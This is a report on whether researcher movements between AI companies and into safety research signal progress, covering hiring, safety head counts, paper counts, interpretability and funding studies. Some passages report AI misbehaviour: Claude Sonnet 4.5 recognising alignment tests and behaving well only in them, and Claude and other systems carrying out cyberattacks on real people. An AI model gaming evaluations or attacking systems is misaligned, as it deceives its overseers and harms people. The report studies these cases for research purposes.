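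Forecasters should compare only scores from the same version of the index, because a change of version can make a company's newer models look worse than its older ones. Muse Spark 1.3 scored 62 in September and Muse Wonder Full scored 56 in October, although Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) describes the Wonder models as the company's most capable. Artificial Analysis probably made the index harder. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists newer versions of two coding tests in the index and classes the older versions as legacy tests.

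The new researchers probably helped, but other things changed too. In June 2025 Meta invested about $14 billion in the data company Scale AI and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead the new unit. Meta also spent heavily on computing power and, with the Muse models, stopped releasing its best models openly. It already had plenty of money and chips when it built Llama 4, so those weren't enough by themselves. The new staff, the new leadership or both probably made a difference, but we can't separate their effects from a single case.

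Several of Meta's recruits soon left, some for OpenAI, Axios reports. Counting only arrivals would therefore overestimate how many people Meta gained. Axios adds that frequent departures can interrupt projects and unsettle the people who remain, so a researcher who joins and quickly leaves might do more harm than good.

OpenAI and Google, the two companies that lost the most people to Meta, stayed competitive. In October, each had a best score of 53 on the index, three points below Meta's. That gap is consistent with Meta having gained at their expense, but Anthropic scored higher than all three without a comparable hiring campaign in 2025, and the ranking changed again within weeks.

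### Google's losses in June 2026

Shazeer announced the move to OpenAI on 17 June 2026. *OpenAI hires Google AI chief Noam Shazeer* (Moyo, 2026) quotes a post in which Shazeer called it a difficult decision. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that Shazeer was one of the people Altman had most wanted to work with since OpenAI began, about ten years earlier. Because OpenAI's interest in Shazeer was long-standing, the timing of the move is weak evidence of what OpenAI had recently discovered.

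Two days later John Jumper, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, announced that he was moving from Google DeepMind to Anthropic (Singh, 2026, *US scientist John Jumper to leave Google DeepMind for Anthropic*). Two of his AlphaFold colleagues, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, also joined Anthropic.

Many people took this as a bad sign for Google. Huxiu quotes a popular online comment that Google was finished because Gemini had depended on Shazeer. On 22 June, shares in Google's parent company, Alphabet, fell by nearly 7% during trading. dpa-AFX's *Alphabet Shares Fall As AI Talent Departures And Competitive Concerns Weigh* (2026) linked the fall to the departures and to worries about competition. Alphabet was worth trillions of dollars, so the fall erased more than $100 billion in value, many times the $2.7 billion Google had reportedly paid to bring Shazeer back.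 Investors were probably treating the departures as evidence of wider problems.

In May, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said the company's next major model would arrive in June. The model never came out, and poor morale at DeepMind contributed to the delay, according to Mills (2026) in *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*.

Jumper may have known about one of these problems directly. 听雨, citing Bloomberg, reports that he had been a core member of Google's AI coding team, and that DeepMind staff and executives had worried for months about Google's lack of a clear plan for coding tools to sell to businesses. Jumper gave no reason for leaving, so any link between this problem and his departure is a guess.

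TechRadar's *‘I also want to feel the frontier’* describes users who had started to think Google would never release its next large model. Google then introduced three Gemini 4 models in about seven weeks.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 30 September | Gemini 4 Argon | 53 on the Intelligence Index, level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra |
| Early November | Gemini 4 Carbon | Narrowly ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 |
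| 18 November | Gemini 4 Neon | First on LiveBench 2.0, with 87.4% |

Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that Argon scored 23 points higher than Google's previous large model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. Argon was also better at coding. It scored 57% on Terminal-Bench 4, which tests whether a model can complete tasks through a computer's command line, up 53 points from Gemini 3.1 Pro. Only Claude Sonnet 5.5 (64%), Claude Opus 5.5 (60%) and GPT-6 Astra (59%) did better. Weak coding tools may have helped drive Jumper away. Within 15 weeks, Google had largely closed the gap in model performance, though it still had to sell the tools.

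The result for Carbon comes from Martindale (2026), in *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model*. Faisal (2026), in *Google's Gemini 4 Neon Takes the LiveBench Crown From OpenAI and Anthropic*, reports that Neon was 2.5 points ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, which tied for second. Faisal adds that Neon had ranked third in the world at its launch a week earlier, so Google's exact position depends on the test.

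There are also reasons to be cautious about Argon. Google first released it only to a small group of cybersecurity partners. Mills notes that Bloomberg reported that some Google employees were disappointed with the model, and that Google called the report inaccurate.

A prediction in June that Google would fall further behind by the end of the year would have been wrong, but the departures may still do harm. Google must have done much of the work on Gemini 4 while Shazeer was still helping to lead it, so the loss might not affect its models until 2027. The departures could also weaken later hiring, as happened in the German departments that Waldinger studied. The falling ratio of arrivals to departures at DeepMind is a reason to watch for this.

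The gains for OpenAI and Anthropic will take time too. OpenAI put Shazeer in charge of research on model architecture, the basic design of its models. A new architecture has to work in small experiments before a company will risk a large training run on it, so any results are unlikely to have reached the models OpenAI released in the autumn.

### The rush to join Anthropic

*Anthropic CEO急了* (新智元, August 2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, reports that at least six former chief technology officers of start-ups worth more than $1 billion joined Anthropic between late 2024 and mid-2026. A search using Claude found eight, seven of whom took jobs without a management title. The article argues that the only reasonable explanation is that these former executives had seen how fast AI capabilities were growing, and that it takes the public 12 to 24 months to learn what such signals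 meant.

The same article gives money as another explanation. It puts the median pay of a junior software engineer at Anthropic at $250,000 a year plus $125,000 in share options. According to its headline, Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, was concerned that new staff were coming for the pay. A source told Axios about the same concern.

Some researchers also expect their skills to lose value as AI takes over more of the work of building AI. This gives them a good reason to accept a large offer now, whichever company makes it. Moves would then become more frequent across the industry without revealing which company was about to succeed.

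To test the claim about technology officers, someone would have to count how many joined OpenAI, Google and Meta over the same period. The forecast also needs a specific outcome, because AI is advancing so quickly that some impressive result is almost certain by August 2028.

Reports of such moves also need checking. On 19 May 2026, the day the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy announced he was joining Anthropic, a false post claiming that Twitter co-founder Jack Dorsey had also joined the company trended.

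### Lilian Weng and self-improving AI

On 27 July 2026 Lilian Weng became the fourth co-founder to leave Thinking Machines. She said being a co-founder was taking a toll on her health and that she wanted a more focused position. Two days later The Information reported that she was returning to OpenAI to work on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems. 新智元 adds that she will lead the work. Weng announced her departure herself, but the news of her new job comes from The Information's report.

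If the report is right, the move is evidence of what OpenAI wants to do, but much weaker evidence of how well the work is going. A company might hire a senior researcher because a project is succeeding and needs to grow, or because the project is stuck and needs new leadership. Georgy Flyorov's inference from missing papers had the same limit.

Even as a sign of direction, Weng's move added little to what OpenAI had already said. In October 2025, nine months before the move, Altman announced that the company aimed to have an AI system working at the level of a research intern by September 2026 and a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. The appointment would have given forecasters more information at a company that had kept its plans secret.

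Several hires in the same area would be a stronger sign than one, because they would show that a company was committing a large share of its staff to that area. But a forecaster could judge progress better by looking at what AI systems can do, for instance in METR's tests.

### How the predictions turned out

Shazeer's 2021 move appears in the table as two predictions because it was informative about Google but misleading about Character.AI. For some rows, nobody made a precise forecast at the time, so the prediction is what a forecaster could reasonably have inferred.

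| Move | Prediction | Correct? | Time taken | What else changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI staff found Anthropic, 2021 | A strong new competitor | Yes | About 2 years to a public model | Billions of dollars from Amazon and Google |
| Shazeer leaves Google, 2021 | Google will be slow to release chatbots | Yes | 1 to 2 years | OpenAI released ChatGPT first |
| Shazeer founds Character.AI, 2021 | A leading AI company | No | Returned to Google after 3 years | Google's $2.7 billion deal |
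| Meta hires dozens of researchers, 2025 | Meta reaches the frontier | Mostly | 14 to 15 months | New leadership, more computing power, closed models |
| Google loses Shazeer and Jumper, 2026 | Google falls further behind | Not so far | 3 to 5 months | Much of Gemini 4 predates the departures |
| Thinking Machines loses four co-founders, 2025–2026 | The company is in trouble | Unclear | Less than 18 months | Large offers from competitors |
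| Weng reportedly joins OpenAI, 2026 | A push towards self-improving AI | Too early to tell | 4 months | OpenAI had already announced the goal |

Three of the five predictions that can be scored were right or mostly right. Coin tosses would do at least that well half the time. The cases also overlap, since three of them involve Shazeer, and all five are well known. A fairer test would include the many researchers who changed companies without making the news.

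The successes took one to two years, while the rankings of AI companies can change in weeks. In mid-October 2026 Google and OpenAI were tied behind Anthropic and Meta on the Intelligence Index, so the June departures might have seemed to be hurting Google, but about five weeks later Google was first on LiveBench.

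## Counts, entry and departures of safety researchers

The size of the safety research field, which aims to prevent harm from AI systems, is uncertain. The most detailed public count, from September 2025, found about 600 full-time equivalents (FTEs, where two half-time workers count as one) in technical research and about 500 in non-technical work such as policy and advocacy. The field also has no ranking like the benchmarks that gave forecasters a rough way to check whether Meta or Google gained from a researcher's move.

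### How many people work on safety

The author of that count had made an earlier one in 2022.

| Type of work | FTEs in 2022 | FTEs in 2025 | Implied growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | 300 | 600 | 26% |
| Non-technical | 100 | 500 | 71% |
| Total | 400 | 1,100 | 40% |

For the 2025 count, the author searched for safety organizations with Google and an AI research tool, then visited their websites. The author used staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and recent publications to judge roughly how many people at each organization worked on safety, but the final figures were guesses.

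The author also fitted a curve to the technical figures for 2010–2025 and got growth of 21% a year, not 26%. The curve covers a longer period, and the author assumed that every organization has had its 2025 staff since the year it began. Google DeepMind, for example, counts as 30 safety researchers from 2010 onward. The curve therefore includes growth from new organizations but not from hiring at existing ones.

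The 2025 list also supports a lower estimate of growth since 2022. Organizations that already existed in 2022 account for about 400 technical FTEs on that list, compared with 300 in the original count. Growth from 400 to the 620 active in 2025 is only about 15% a year. The 2022 model, in which each organization grew steadily from nothing, gave 28% a year. A forecast that starts from 600 people in 2025 reaches about 900 in 2028 at 15% annual growth and 1,200 at 26%.

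Some of the apparent growth since 2022 therefore comes from organizations that the first count missed or underestimated. A change in method reduces the apparent growth, because the 2022 total included about 80 independent researchers, academics and trainees whom the author found mostly through an online forum, and the 2025 count has no such category.

The non-technical figures are even harder to compare. The first count covered research on policy and governance, while the second also included campaign groups and 50 people at the European AI Office, a regulator. Organizations that existed in 2022 account for almost 300 of the 489 people on the 2025 list, so new organizations can explain only about half of the increase from 100 to 500.

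Both counts leave out people, including many academics, who work on safety at organizations that don't describe themselves as safety organizations. They also leave out company staff who spend part of their time on safety, and readers pointed out that several Chinese groups were missing. The list gives the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley 10 technical FTEs, but a researcher there put the number at about 18. Other entries are too high. For example, the list gives the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence 25 people, but someone who works there estimated that perhaps a quarter of its work concerned the risks of very advanced AI.

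No comparable count exists for 2026. A review of hiring in the field that spring listed such a count among its biggest gaps in information. Training programs expected to graduate 2,000–2,500 people during the year, so the next count will depend heavily on how many of them stay in the field.

People in the field also disagree about whose work should count. In June 2026 the post *PSA* argued that almost nobody was directly working on how to align superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people. It described meeting someone who assumed that a large part of the safety community was doing this. One alignment researcher commented on the original version of the post, *psa almost nobody is working on alignment*, that a few hundred people were doing direct alignment work, if that includes making current models more honest and learning to supervise them on difficult tasks.

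The disagreement is mostly about whether methods developed on current models will still work on much more capable ones. The commenter expected many of the lessons to carry over, but saw a real chance that they would fail if AI began improving very quickly. In that case, the relevant count would be much smaller than 600, because the 2025 list has only about a dozen people at active organizations devoted to alignment theory or to the mathematics of goal-directed agents.

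### Counts of papers

Papers are easier to count than people, but the totals depend just as much on definitions. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) used language models to classify papers from ten conferences based on their titles and abstracts. It defined safety as work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems, so a paper on the reliability of a medical image classifier would not count. A similar project covered three machine learning conferences. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* used a much broader definition and searched all research with an English title and abstract.

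| Count | Period | Safety papers | Share of papers covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silva, ten conferences | 2020–2025 | 2,182 | 0.5% in 2020, 6.4% in 2025 |
| Three machine learning conferences | 2019–2026 | 2,328 | 0.3% in 2019, 8.3% in 2026 |
| ETO, all AI research | 2018–2023 | About 45,000 | About 2% overall |

The three-conference count includes only 215 safety papers through the end of 2023, compared with 45,000 in ETO's count. ETO's figures also differ between versions. ETO attributed 30% of safety articles from 2018–2023 to authors at American organizations, but its *ai safety* page gives 21% for 2019–2024. Moving the period by one year is unlikely to have caused such a large drop, so the method or coverage probably changed.

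The three conferences accepted 48 safety papers in 2022 and 744 in 2025, more than 15 times as many, while the number of technical FTEs roughly doubled. Most of the new papers came from people outside the dedicated safety organizations. Five of the nine safety papers in 2019 had a link to a known safety organization or funder, compared with only 150 of 954 in 2026. New authors probably explain most of the growth, as Li, Niu and colleagues found for computer science, but head counts of safety researchers leave most of them out.

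Some of the growth may come from relabeling. A researcher who described a paper as robustness work in 2021 might describe similar work as safety in 2025, and a classifier based on abstracts would count it as a new safety paper. Counts of conference papers also miss work that researchers publish as reports or blog posts. Only nine of the 2,328 papers were about AI control, which studies how to use a model safely even if it is trying to cause harm.

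The timing of entry into safety research resembles that of students and researchers entering AI generally. Safety's share of papers at the three conferences made its largest jump, from 1.5% in 2023 to 4.2% in 2024, more than a year after the release of ChatGPT. ETO's data and the count of non-technical staff both show faster growth from about 2023. Entry into safety research therefore gave little early warning of advances in AI capability.

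### What the numbers should predict

To test whether safety head counts predict progress, a forecaster has to define progress. The number of papers is unsuitable because new researchers add to it by definition. The number of harmful incidents is also misleading, because more capable models can cause more harm even while safety methods improve. A larger safety staff will also find failures that a smaller one would have missed, so hiring safety researchers could appear to make AI more dangerous.

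Silva found that 94% of safety papers rely on automated metrics. But a score can improve for the wrong reason. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, gives an example. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behavior had dropped to 0%. The model had become better at recognizing tests and choosing the most ethical action in them. Anthropic's researchers identified a pattern of internal activity associated with recognizing a test and subtracted it while the model ran. The rate rose to about 8%, and this was only a partial correction. A forecaster who relied on the original score would have wrongly recorded a breakthrough.

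Independent checks could catch such errors, but they seem to be rare. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes a pilot study of good research practice in alignment papers. The papers usually stated their limitations, but none had independent verification. The pilot was preparation for a sample of at least 30 papers, so this is an early indication, not an estimate for the whole field.

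Some alignment failures can be measured well enough for AI systems to work on reducing them. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had AI agents at Anthropic work as alignment researchers. The agents reduced ten such failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. The result may not carry over to larger models, or to failures that nobody yet knows how to measure.

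Judging which research is worth doing is harder to automate. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to choose the better safety research proposal in each of 92 pairs that experts had labelled. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time. Random guessing would score at least that well about 4% of the time, and testing several models makes it more likely that one will do so by luck. When Sarah Wang repeated the test with three newer models in November 2026, two scored near chance and one scored below it.

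People did better but still matched the experts' label on only an estimated 77% of pairs, so expert opinion is a noisy measure of progress too. If a funder asked experts whether a field had advanced after 100 people joined it, the answer could depend a good deal on which experts the funder asked.

Together, these results limit what a forecaster can learn from head counts. The effect of extra staff is easiest to test in work on failures that can be scored reliably, but AI agents can now do much of that work, so the number of humans matters less. Human judgement still seems to matter most in choosing problems and recognizing good work, where nobody can reliably measure the outcome.

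### Interpretability

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model. Its most ambitious goal is to reverse-engineer the whole network by breaking it into understandable parts and explaining how they produce the model's behavior. The field had a stated goal and drew many new people from about 2022, so it is a better case than safety research as a whole for testing whether the movement of researchers is an early sign of progress.

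The 2025 head count includes ten organizations classified mainly as interpretability groups, with 122 FTEs in total. Anthropic, founded in 2021, accounts for 40 of these. The other nine were founded in 2022–2024, and the largest is Goodfire, a company with 29. Founding dates don't show when an organization's members took up the subject, but conference papers also suggest that interpretability has grown recently. Adversarial robustness, which tries to make models resist inputs designed to fool them, was the largest safety topic in 2020–2022. Interpretability overtook it in 2023 and by mid-2026 made up 28% of all safety papers at the three conferences. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) lists 100–200 FTEs working on *Reverse engineering* alone.

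This inflow has so far been a false sign that researchers would soon be able to explain a whole model. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Smith and seven colleagues announced on 1 December 2025 that Google DeepMind's team had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering over the past year. They were disappointed by their own and others' progress, and most existing techniques struggled with the behavior that now mattered most, such as long chains of reasoning and work in complicated environments.

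The team now picks a practical safety problem and a test to measure its progress, such as finding a hidden goal that other researchers have deliberately trained into a model. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, explained the change the next day in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, and cited Anthropic's work on Sonnet 4.5 as an important influence.

Anthropic announced a similar change a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote on 3 December that the interpretability team had mainly pursued a full understanding of how models work, but now gave priority to research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Full understanding had proved difficult, and the need for practical tools had grown because newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier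 Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, so reading what it writes is a less reliable way to catch bad behavior. Claude and other AI systems had also carried out cyberattacks on real people and systems, and investigators needed to know what the models had been "thinking" at the time.

Some of the tools work, but they aren't yet reliable enough to be the main defense. Anthropic has trained Claude to translate its internal activity into readable text, and Lindsey reports that the company monitors models in use with systems based on such methods.

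The inflow of researchers into interpretability preceded useful tools by about three years, counting from 2022 to the repair of the Sonnet 4.5 test in 2025, but it is unclear whether the inflow was a good sign of progress. The researchers had set out to do something else, and a forecast that "interpretability will prove useful" would have been too vague to be proved wrong. It is also hard to say how much the number of researchers mattered, because Anthropic's own team repaired the test with a fairly simple technique and might have done so even if hardly anyone else had joined the field. A fair check of whether inflows predict progress would have needed specific forecasts made in 2022, both for interpretability and for safety topics that attracted few people.

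Opinion outside the two companies is mixed. Hadas Orgad of Harvard University and co-authors write that the subject has become large and active but that many people think it lacks practical impact. An interpretability researcher at OpenAI has argued for keeping the ambitious goal. The changes at Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not prove that full explanation is impossible, and the researchers who still pursue it may be right.

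The two announcements each described a shift that had begun about a year earlier. A count based on employers would have missed both shifts, because the researchers changed what they worked on without changing jobs. Someone who read the teams' papers as they came out might have noticed the shifts months before the announcements.

### Departures and protests

Staff at AI companies often see models months before the public does, so their resignations might give early warning of danger. Agrawal and colleagues found that departures predicted share returns better than arrivals did, which offers some support for watching departures.

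The best-known departures were from OpenAI's Superalignment team, which the company set up in July 2023 to find ways of controlling AI much more capable than people. The team had about 20 members. In May 2024 its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned within days of each other, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike said publicly that OpenAI had put new products ahead of safety, then joined Anthropic.

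These departures hardly reduced the number of safety researchers in the field. Jeff Wu, another member of the team, also went to Anthropic in 2024 but later left. Miles Brundage, who had led policy research at OpenAI, left the company the same year and later founded AVERI, which aims to audit AI companies. These details come from *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (不懂经, 2026), an article on the Chinese site Huxiu that draws on New York magazine's interviews with eight people who had left OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind.

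The conflict over safety at AI companies became more public in 2026. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September and criticized its safety practices, and several colleagues who stayed endorsed the criticism. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 people backed a petition called "pacing the frontier", which employees at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had signed. A count of departing safety researchers would leave out Coxon because his job was to make models more capable, even though no other resignation that autumn drew as much attention to safety.

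Coxon's account is the closest of these to a warning based on private knowledge. According to 不懂经, Coxon had seen what Anthropic expected from its next models and feared that they, or the generation after, would have research ideas as good as a human researcher's. People might then lose control of the research itself. The claim about capability could be tested against the next few models.

But OpenAI's plan to automate AI research and METR's test results were already public, so it is unclear how much the resignation added to what was known. People who leave could make this easier to judge by giving a third party a dated prediction to open a year or two later.

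Knowledge of the danger also does not explain who left and who stayed. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, was still working there in September 2026 when he said the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years was above 10%. The colleagues who endorsed Coxon's concerns had seen similar evidence but made a different choice, at least partly because they differed with Coxon on whether working at the company made things better.

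Most of the stated reasons for leaving were about policy. Coxon decided to leave after a conversation about Anthropic's plans for the coming year. Some people in it had given up hope that regulation would arrive in time. David Robinson, who had overseen the safety reports for twelve OpenAI model releases, objected to a culture of rushing from one launch to the next and fixing problems afterward. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, complained that its leaders listened carefully to concerns, agreed with them and did nothing. Others told New York magazine that they opposed military work, or thought they could study AI's effect on jobs better from outside.

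If policy disputes drive departures, people should leave after company decisions, whether or not a new model is close, and fewer should leave when the company changes course. Nobody has matched resignation dates to decisions to test this. Curi reports that researchers influenced company policy while still employed. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a political group that some researchers had criticized, and OpenAI backed a transparency bill in Illinois and an auditing bill in California. Curi adds that executives were also responding to public hostility towards AI.

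Ordinary turnover could produce many of the same headlines. Suppose a safety team has 20 people and each has a 15% chance of leaving in any year. On average three will leave, but in about 17% of years five or more will. With five such teams at different companies, at least one will lose five or more people in about 61% of years. Ordinary turnover explains the Superalignment case less well, because both leaders left within days of each other and one of them gave safety as a reason. To judge most other cases, a forecaster would need to compare the departure rates of safety staff and other researchers at the same company, and companies don't publish those rates.

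Public statements are an incomplete record too. In 2024 OpenAI let departing employees keep shares they had already earned only if they promised not to criticize the company. Kokotajlo refused to sign and still kept his shares, but others may have stayed quiet for fear of losing theirs, so silence is weak evidence that someone left happy. Dismissals also need separate treatment. On 1 October 2026 OpenAI fired three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, which is better evidence of the company's tolerance for dissent than of what those employees believed.

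Even departures clearly driven by safety concerns were a poor guide to which company would have trouble. Researchers left OpenAI for Anthropic in 2024, which might reasonably have suggested that Anthropic would have fewer safety failures. Two years later, Anthropic was investigating its own models' attacks on real computer systems. Its failures may still have been fewer or less serious than OpenAI's, but a fair comparison would have to account for how widely people use each company's models and how hard each company looks for problems.

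## What happens when funders move researchers on purpose

When many researchers enter a topic, as they have in interpretability, a funder could conclude either that the topic is promising and deserves more money, or that it has enough people and the money should go elsewhere.

### Following researchers or funding what they neglect

The case for funders following researchers is that researchers know better which problems they can solve. A topic that has attracted many people also has mentors, shared tools and colleagues who can spot mistakes, so someone with a new grant can start useful work quickly. If researchers dislike changing direction, a funder will get more research for the same money by going along with their choices than by paying them to switch.

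The case for funding neglected topics is that an extra person usually adds more where few people are working. In the idea production function with λ = 0.75, one more researcher's contribution is proportional to L^(−0.25), so the next person in a topic with 16 researchers adds twice as much as the next person in a similar topic with 256. Popular topics also attract companies and other funders, so a grant there may pay for work that would have happened anyway.

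But the same calculation shows that neglect alone isn't a very strong reason to choose a topic. An additional researcher is still half as valuable in a topic that has 16 times as many people, so the popular topic is the better choice if its problems are more than twice as important or twice as easy to solve. The formula also doesn't account for the lack of mentors in a very small topic, and some topics are small because researchers have good reasons to avoid them.

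Funding can also draw researchers into a field. Many speech researchers entered language processing when DARPA sponsored evaluations in that field, and left when the evaluations ended. Before trying to repeat this on purpose, a funder would want to know how much it costs to move people, how good their work is afterward and whether they stay.

### The price of a change of direction

In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) estimated how much money it takes to change what a scientist works on. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) runs open competitions in which scientists choose their own topics, but it also issues requests for applications, which set money aside for subjects the agency chooses. NIH staff told Myers that they use these requests to fill "portfolio gaps", meaning areas where the agency had no active grants, so most requests are attempts to move scientists into neglected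 work.

Myers scored how similar each request was to each scientist's earlier papers, then looked at who applied. Of 20.2 million pairings of a scientist with a request, about one in 1,800 led to an application. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top 1% for similarity had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile. Larger budgets also attracted applicants, but less strongly. In versions of the model that allowed for expected competition, a one-standard-deviation increase in similarity had roughly three to six times the effect of a one-standard-deviation increase in money.

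Getting a scientist to move by one standard deviation takes a fourfold increase in funds, or an extra $1 million a year, according to an abstract of the 2018 working paper, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018). One standard deviation is a small move. In one of Myers's examples, a researcher has tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. A very similar next project would be a monkey trial of a dengue vaccine, and a project about one standard deviation further away would be a monkey trial of a DNA vaccine for a monkey relative of HIV.

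First-year awards under the NIH requests were only about 9% larger than open awards in the same research area and year, far short of four times the money, and the chance of winning was slightly lower. The requests probably attracted mostly people who were already close to the topic. A call for alignment proposals might also attract mostly people already close to the topic, such as machine learning researchers who can describe their existing work as alignment.

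Moving researchers into alignment could cost less than moving biomedical scientists between topics. A biomedical scientist who changes topic may need different equipment, and a single piece often costs more than $100,000, whereas many AI researchers can keep using the same computers. The NIH requests also targeted areas that scientists had avoided, and it should cost less to move people into a topic they already find attractive.

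Myers found that targeted grants may still be worth their extra cost, because more productive scientists pursue them. Applicants for targeted grants had published about as many papers as applicants for open grants before the funding decision (17.3 versus 17.5 as first or last author), but published more afterwards (10.3 versus 9.0). These are simple averages, so the difference may be due to the applicants' fields.

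A funder can also lower the barriers to moving rather than raise pay. The NIH (2025) announced a grant that requires applicants to describe a change in their research direction and forbids preliminary data. The ban on preliminary data removes an advantage of people already working on a topic.

### The pivot penalty

People who move also tend to produce less influential work at first. Hill and colleagues (2025) called this the pivot penalty in a study of millions of papers and patents. They measured how far a paper had moved from its author's earlier work by comparing the journals it cited with those the author had cited before. About 7.4% of the papers that moved least were among the 5% most cited in their field and year, compared with 2.2% of those that moved furthest. The penalty also appeared when the COVID-19 pandemic drew scientists into new work, so it isn't only because weaker researchers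 are more likely to move.

Citations may understate what a researcher who moves contributes. An anonymous reviewer suggested in *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025) that the rewards of a move may come later and that the study had not explored the benefits of moving enough. A funder might also accept a lower chance of a highly cited paper in exchange for progress on a neglected problem.

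Beginners have less to lose by changing fields, but they also tend to do worse when they change. Xiang, David and colleagues (2026), in *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots*, analyzed 171,347 applications to doctoral programs at a large American university from 2013 to 2023. In 38.5% of them, the applicant wanted to leave the field of their last degree. After adjustment for grades and other characteristics, the average change of field was associated with a 0.8 percentage point lower chance of admission, when the overall admission rate was 15%. Among those who enrolled, students who had changed fields graduated at a rate about 11% lower at any given time.

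Xiang and colleagues found no clear difference in early publications or citations between newcomers to a field and other students, either on average or among the most successful. Newcomers took longer to finish, but their early work seemed about as good, which is mildly encouraging for a funder who wants to bring physicists or mathematicians into alignment research. However, the study covers only people whom an admissions committee had accepted, so it doesn't show how newcomers would do in a less selective program. A recommendation from someone in the new field seemed to remove about three-quarters of the admission penalty for newcomers, though this result was not statistically significant with the main measure of distance.

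Two other studies seem to show that moving benefits researchers. In *Become a better you* (Yu, Szymanski and Jia, 2021), physicists whose topics changed most between their first eight and last eight papers were the most likely to receive more citations for the later ones, and their productivity did not suffer. But the sample contains only physicists with at least 16 papers, so it leaves out anyone who changed direction and then failed to publish, and a funder has to pay for those failures too. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this bias in the sample.

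The evidence from deep learning is more relevant. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (Bao, Lu and Li, 2025) followed 5,359 researchers who had published at ICML or NeurIPS in the decade before deep learning took over. It scored how similar each researcher's new papers were to their earlier ones, from 0 to 100. Before 2013, similarity made little difference to citations. Afterward, a score ten points higher was associated with a citation rank about two percentiles lower, but also with about 0.3 more papers a year at those conferences. Previously successful researchers were slower to change.

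So moving may be worthwhile when a field's methods are changing quickly, and harmful when they aren't. But Bao and colleagues knew which method had won, and a funder has to choose before that is clear. A funder who paid researchers to leave kernel methods in 2008 would have looked wise five years later. If the funder had paid them to move to some other promising technique, they would probably have suffered the penalty for moving without the benefit.

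### Doctors who trained at the NIH during the Vietnam War

A program can also bring in people who might otherwise never have done research. During the Vietnam War, the US government drafted about 6,000 of the 9,000 doctors who graduated each year. Because two or three years of research training at the NIH counted as military service, many young doctors applied despite having little interest in a research career. Anthony Fauci, who later led the NIH's infectious disease institute, said he came because "I didn't have any choice".

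*Long-term Effects from Early Exposure to Research* (Azoulay, Greenblatt and Heggeness, 2019) compares 1,929 men who attended with 1,146 who reached the interview stage between 1965 and 1975 but did not attend. An archivist made the comparison possible by finding the unsuccessful applicants' index cards, which historians had thought were destroyed.

The people who attended had stronger records, so a simple comparison would exaggerate the program's effect. To correct for this, Azoulay and colleagues reweighted the two groups to match on factors such as medical school and earlier publications. Miserocchi and colleagues did much the same with accepted and rejected conference authors.

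| Outcome | Attended | Did not attend | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| First job mainly in research | 69% | 46% | 15 to 21 percentage points |
| Papers over a career | 77.7 | 37.2 | 61% to 68% more |
| Nobel Prizes | 7 | 0 | Not estimated |

Much of the effect came from turning doctors into researchers. When Azoulay and colleagues compared only people whose first job was in research, the difference in output was sometimes only half as large. The share of attendees in research jobs fell from 69% at the start of their careers to 52% at the end, so even this program lost about a quarter of the researchers it had apparently recruited.

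The estimates would still be too high if the interviewers could recognize talent that did not show up on paper. The draft lottery might have solved this problem by randomly making some applicants more likely to attend, but lottery numbers turned out not to predict attendance. Hidden talent is a less likely explanation, though, because the effect was at least as large among applicants who had never published, about whom the interviewers had little information. Interviewers also did not always choose on scientific promise. Harold Varmus, who later won a Nobel Prize, believed he got in largely because he had studied literature and his interviewer's wife was a poet.

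People who trained for three years published 101% more than non-attendees over their careers, compared with 48% more for those who trained for two. However, supervisors may have kept the best people for a third year after seeing them work for two.

A modern training program probably wouldn't do as well. The draft sent an unusually large number of talented young doctors to one place, and later attempts to copy the original program elsewhere were not very successful. Its trainees also stayed at least two years, while many alignment programs last only a few months.

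### Alignment training programs

MATS, which began in 2021, is one of the best-known of these programs. It pairs people who want to do alignment research with experienced mentors for about ten weeks, and has far more applicants than places. Each place costs tens of thousands of dollars, including living costs, office space and computing.

Low acceptance rates show that places are scarce, but they overstate how many people are turned away from the field. Suppose 1,000 people all apply to the same four programs, each with 50 places. Each program accepts 5% of its applicants, but 20% of the people get a place. A funder would need the programs to compare their applicant lists to find out how many capable people the field is losing.

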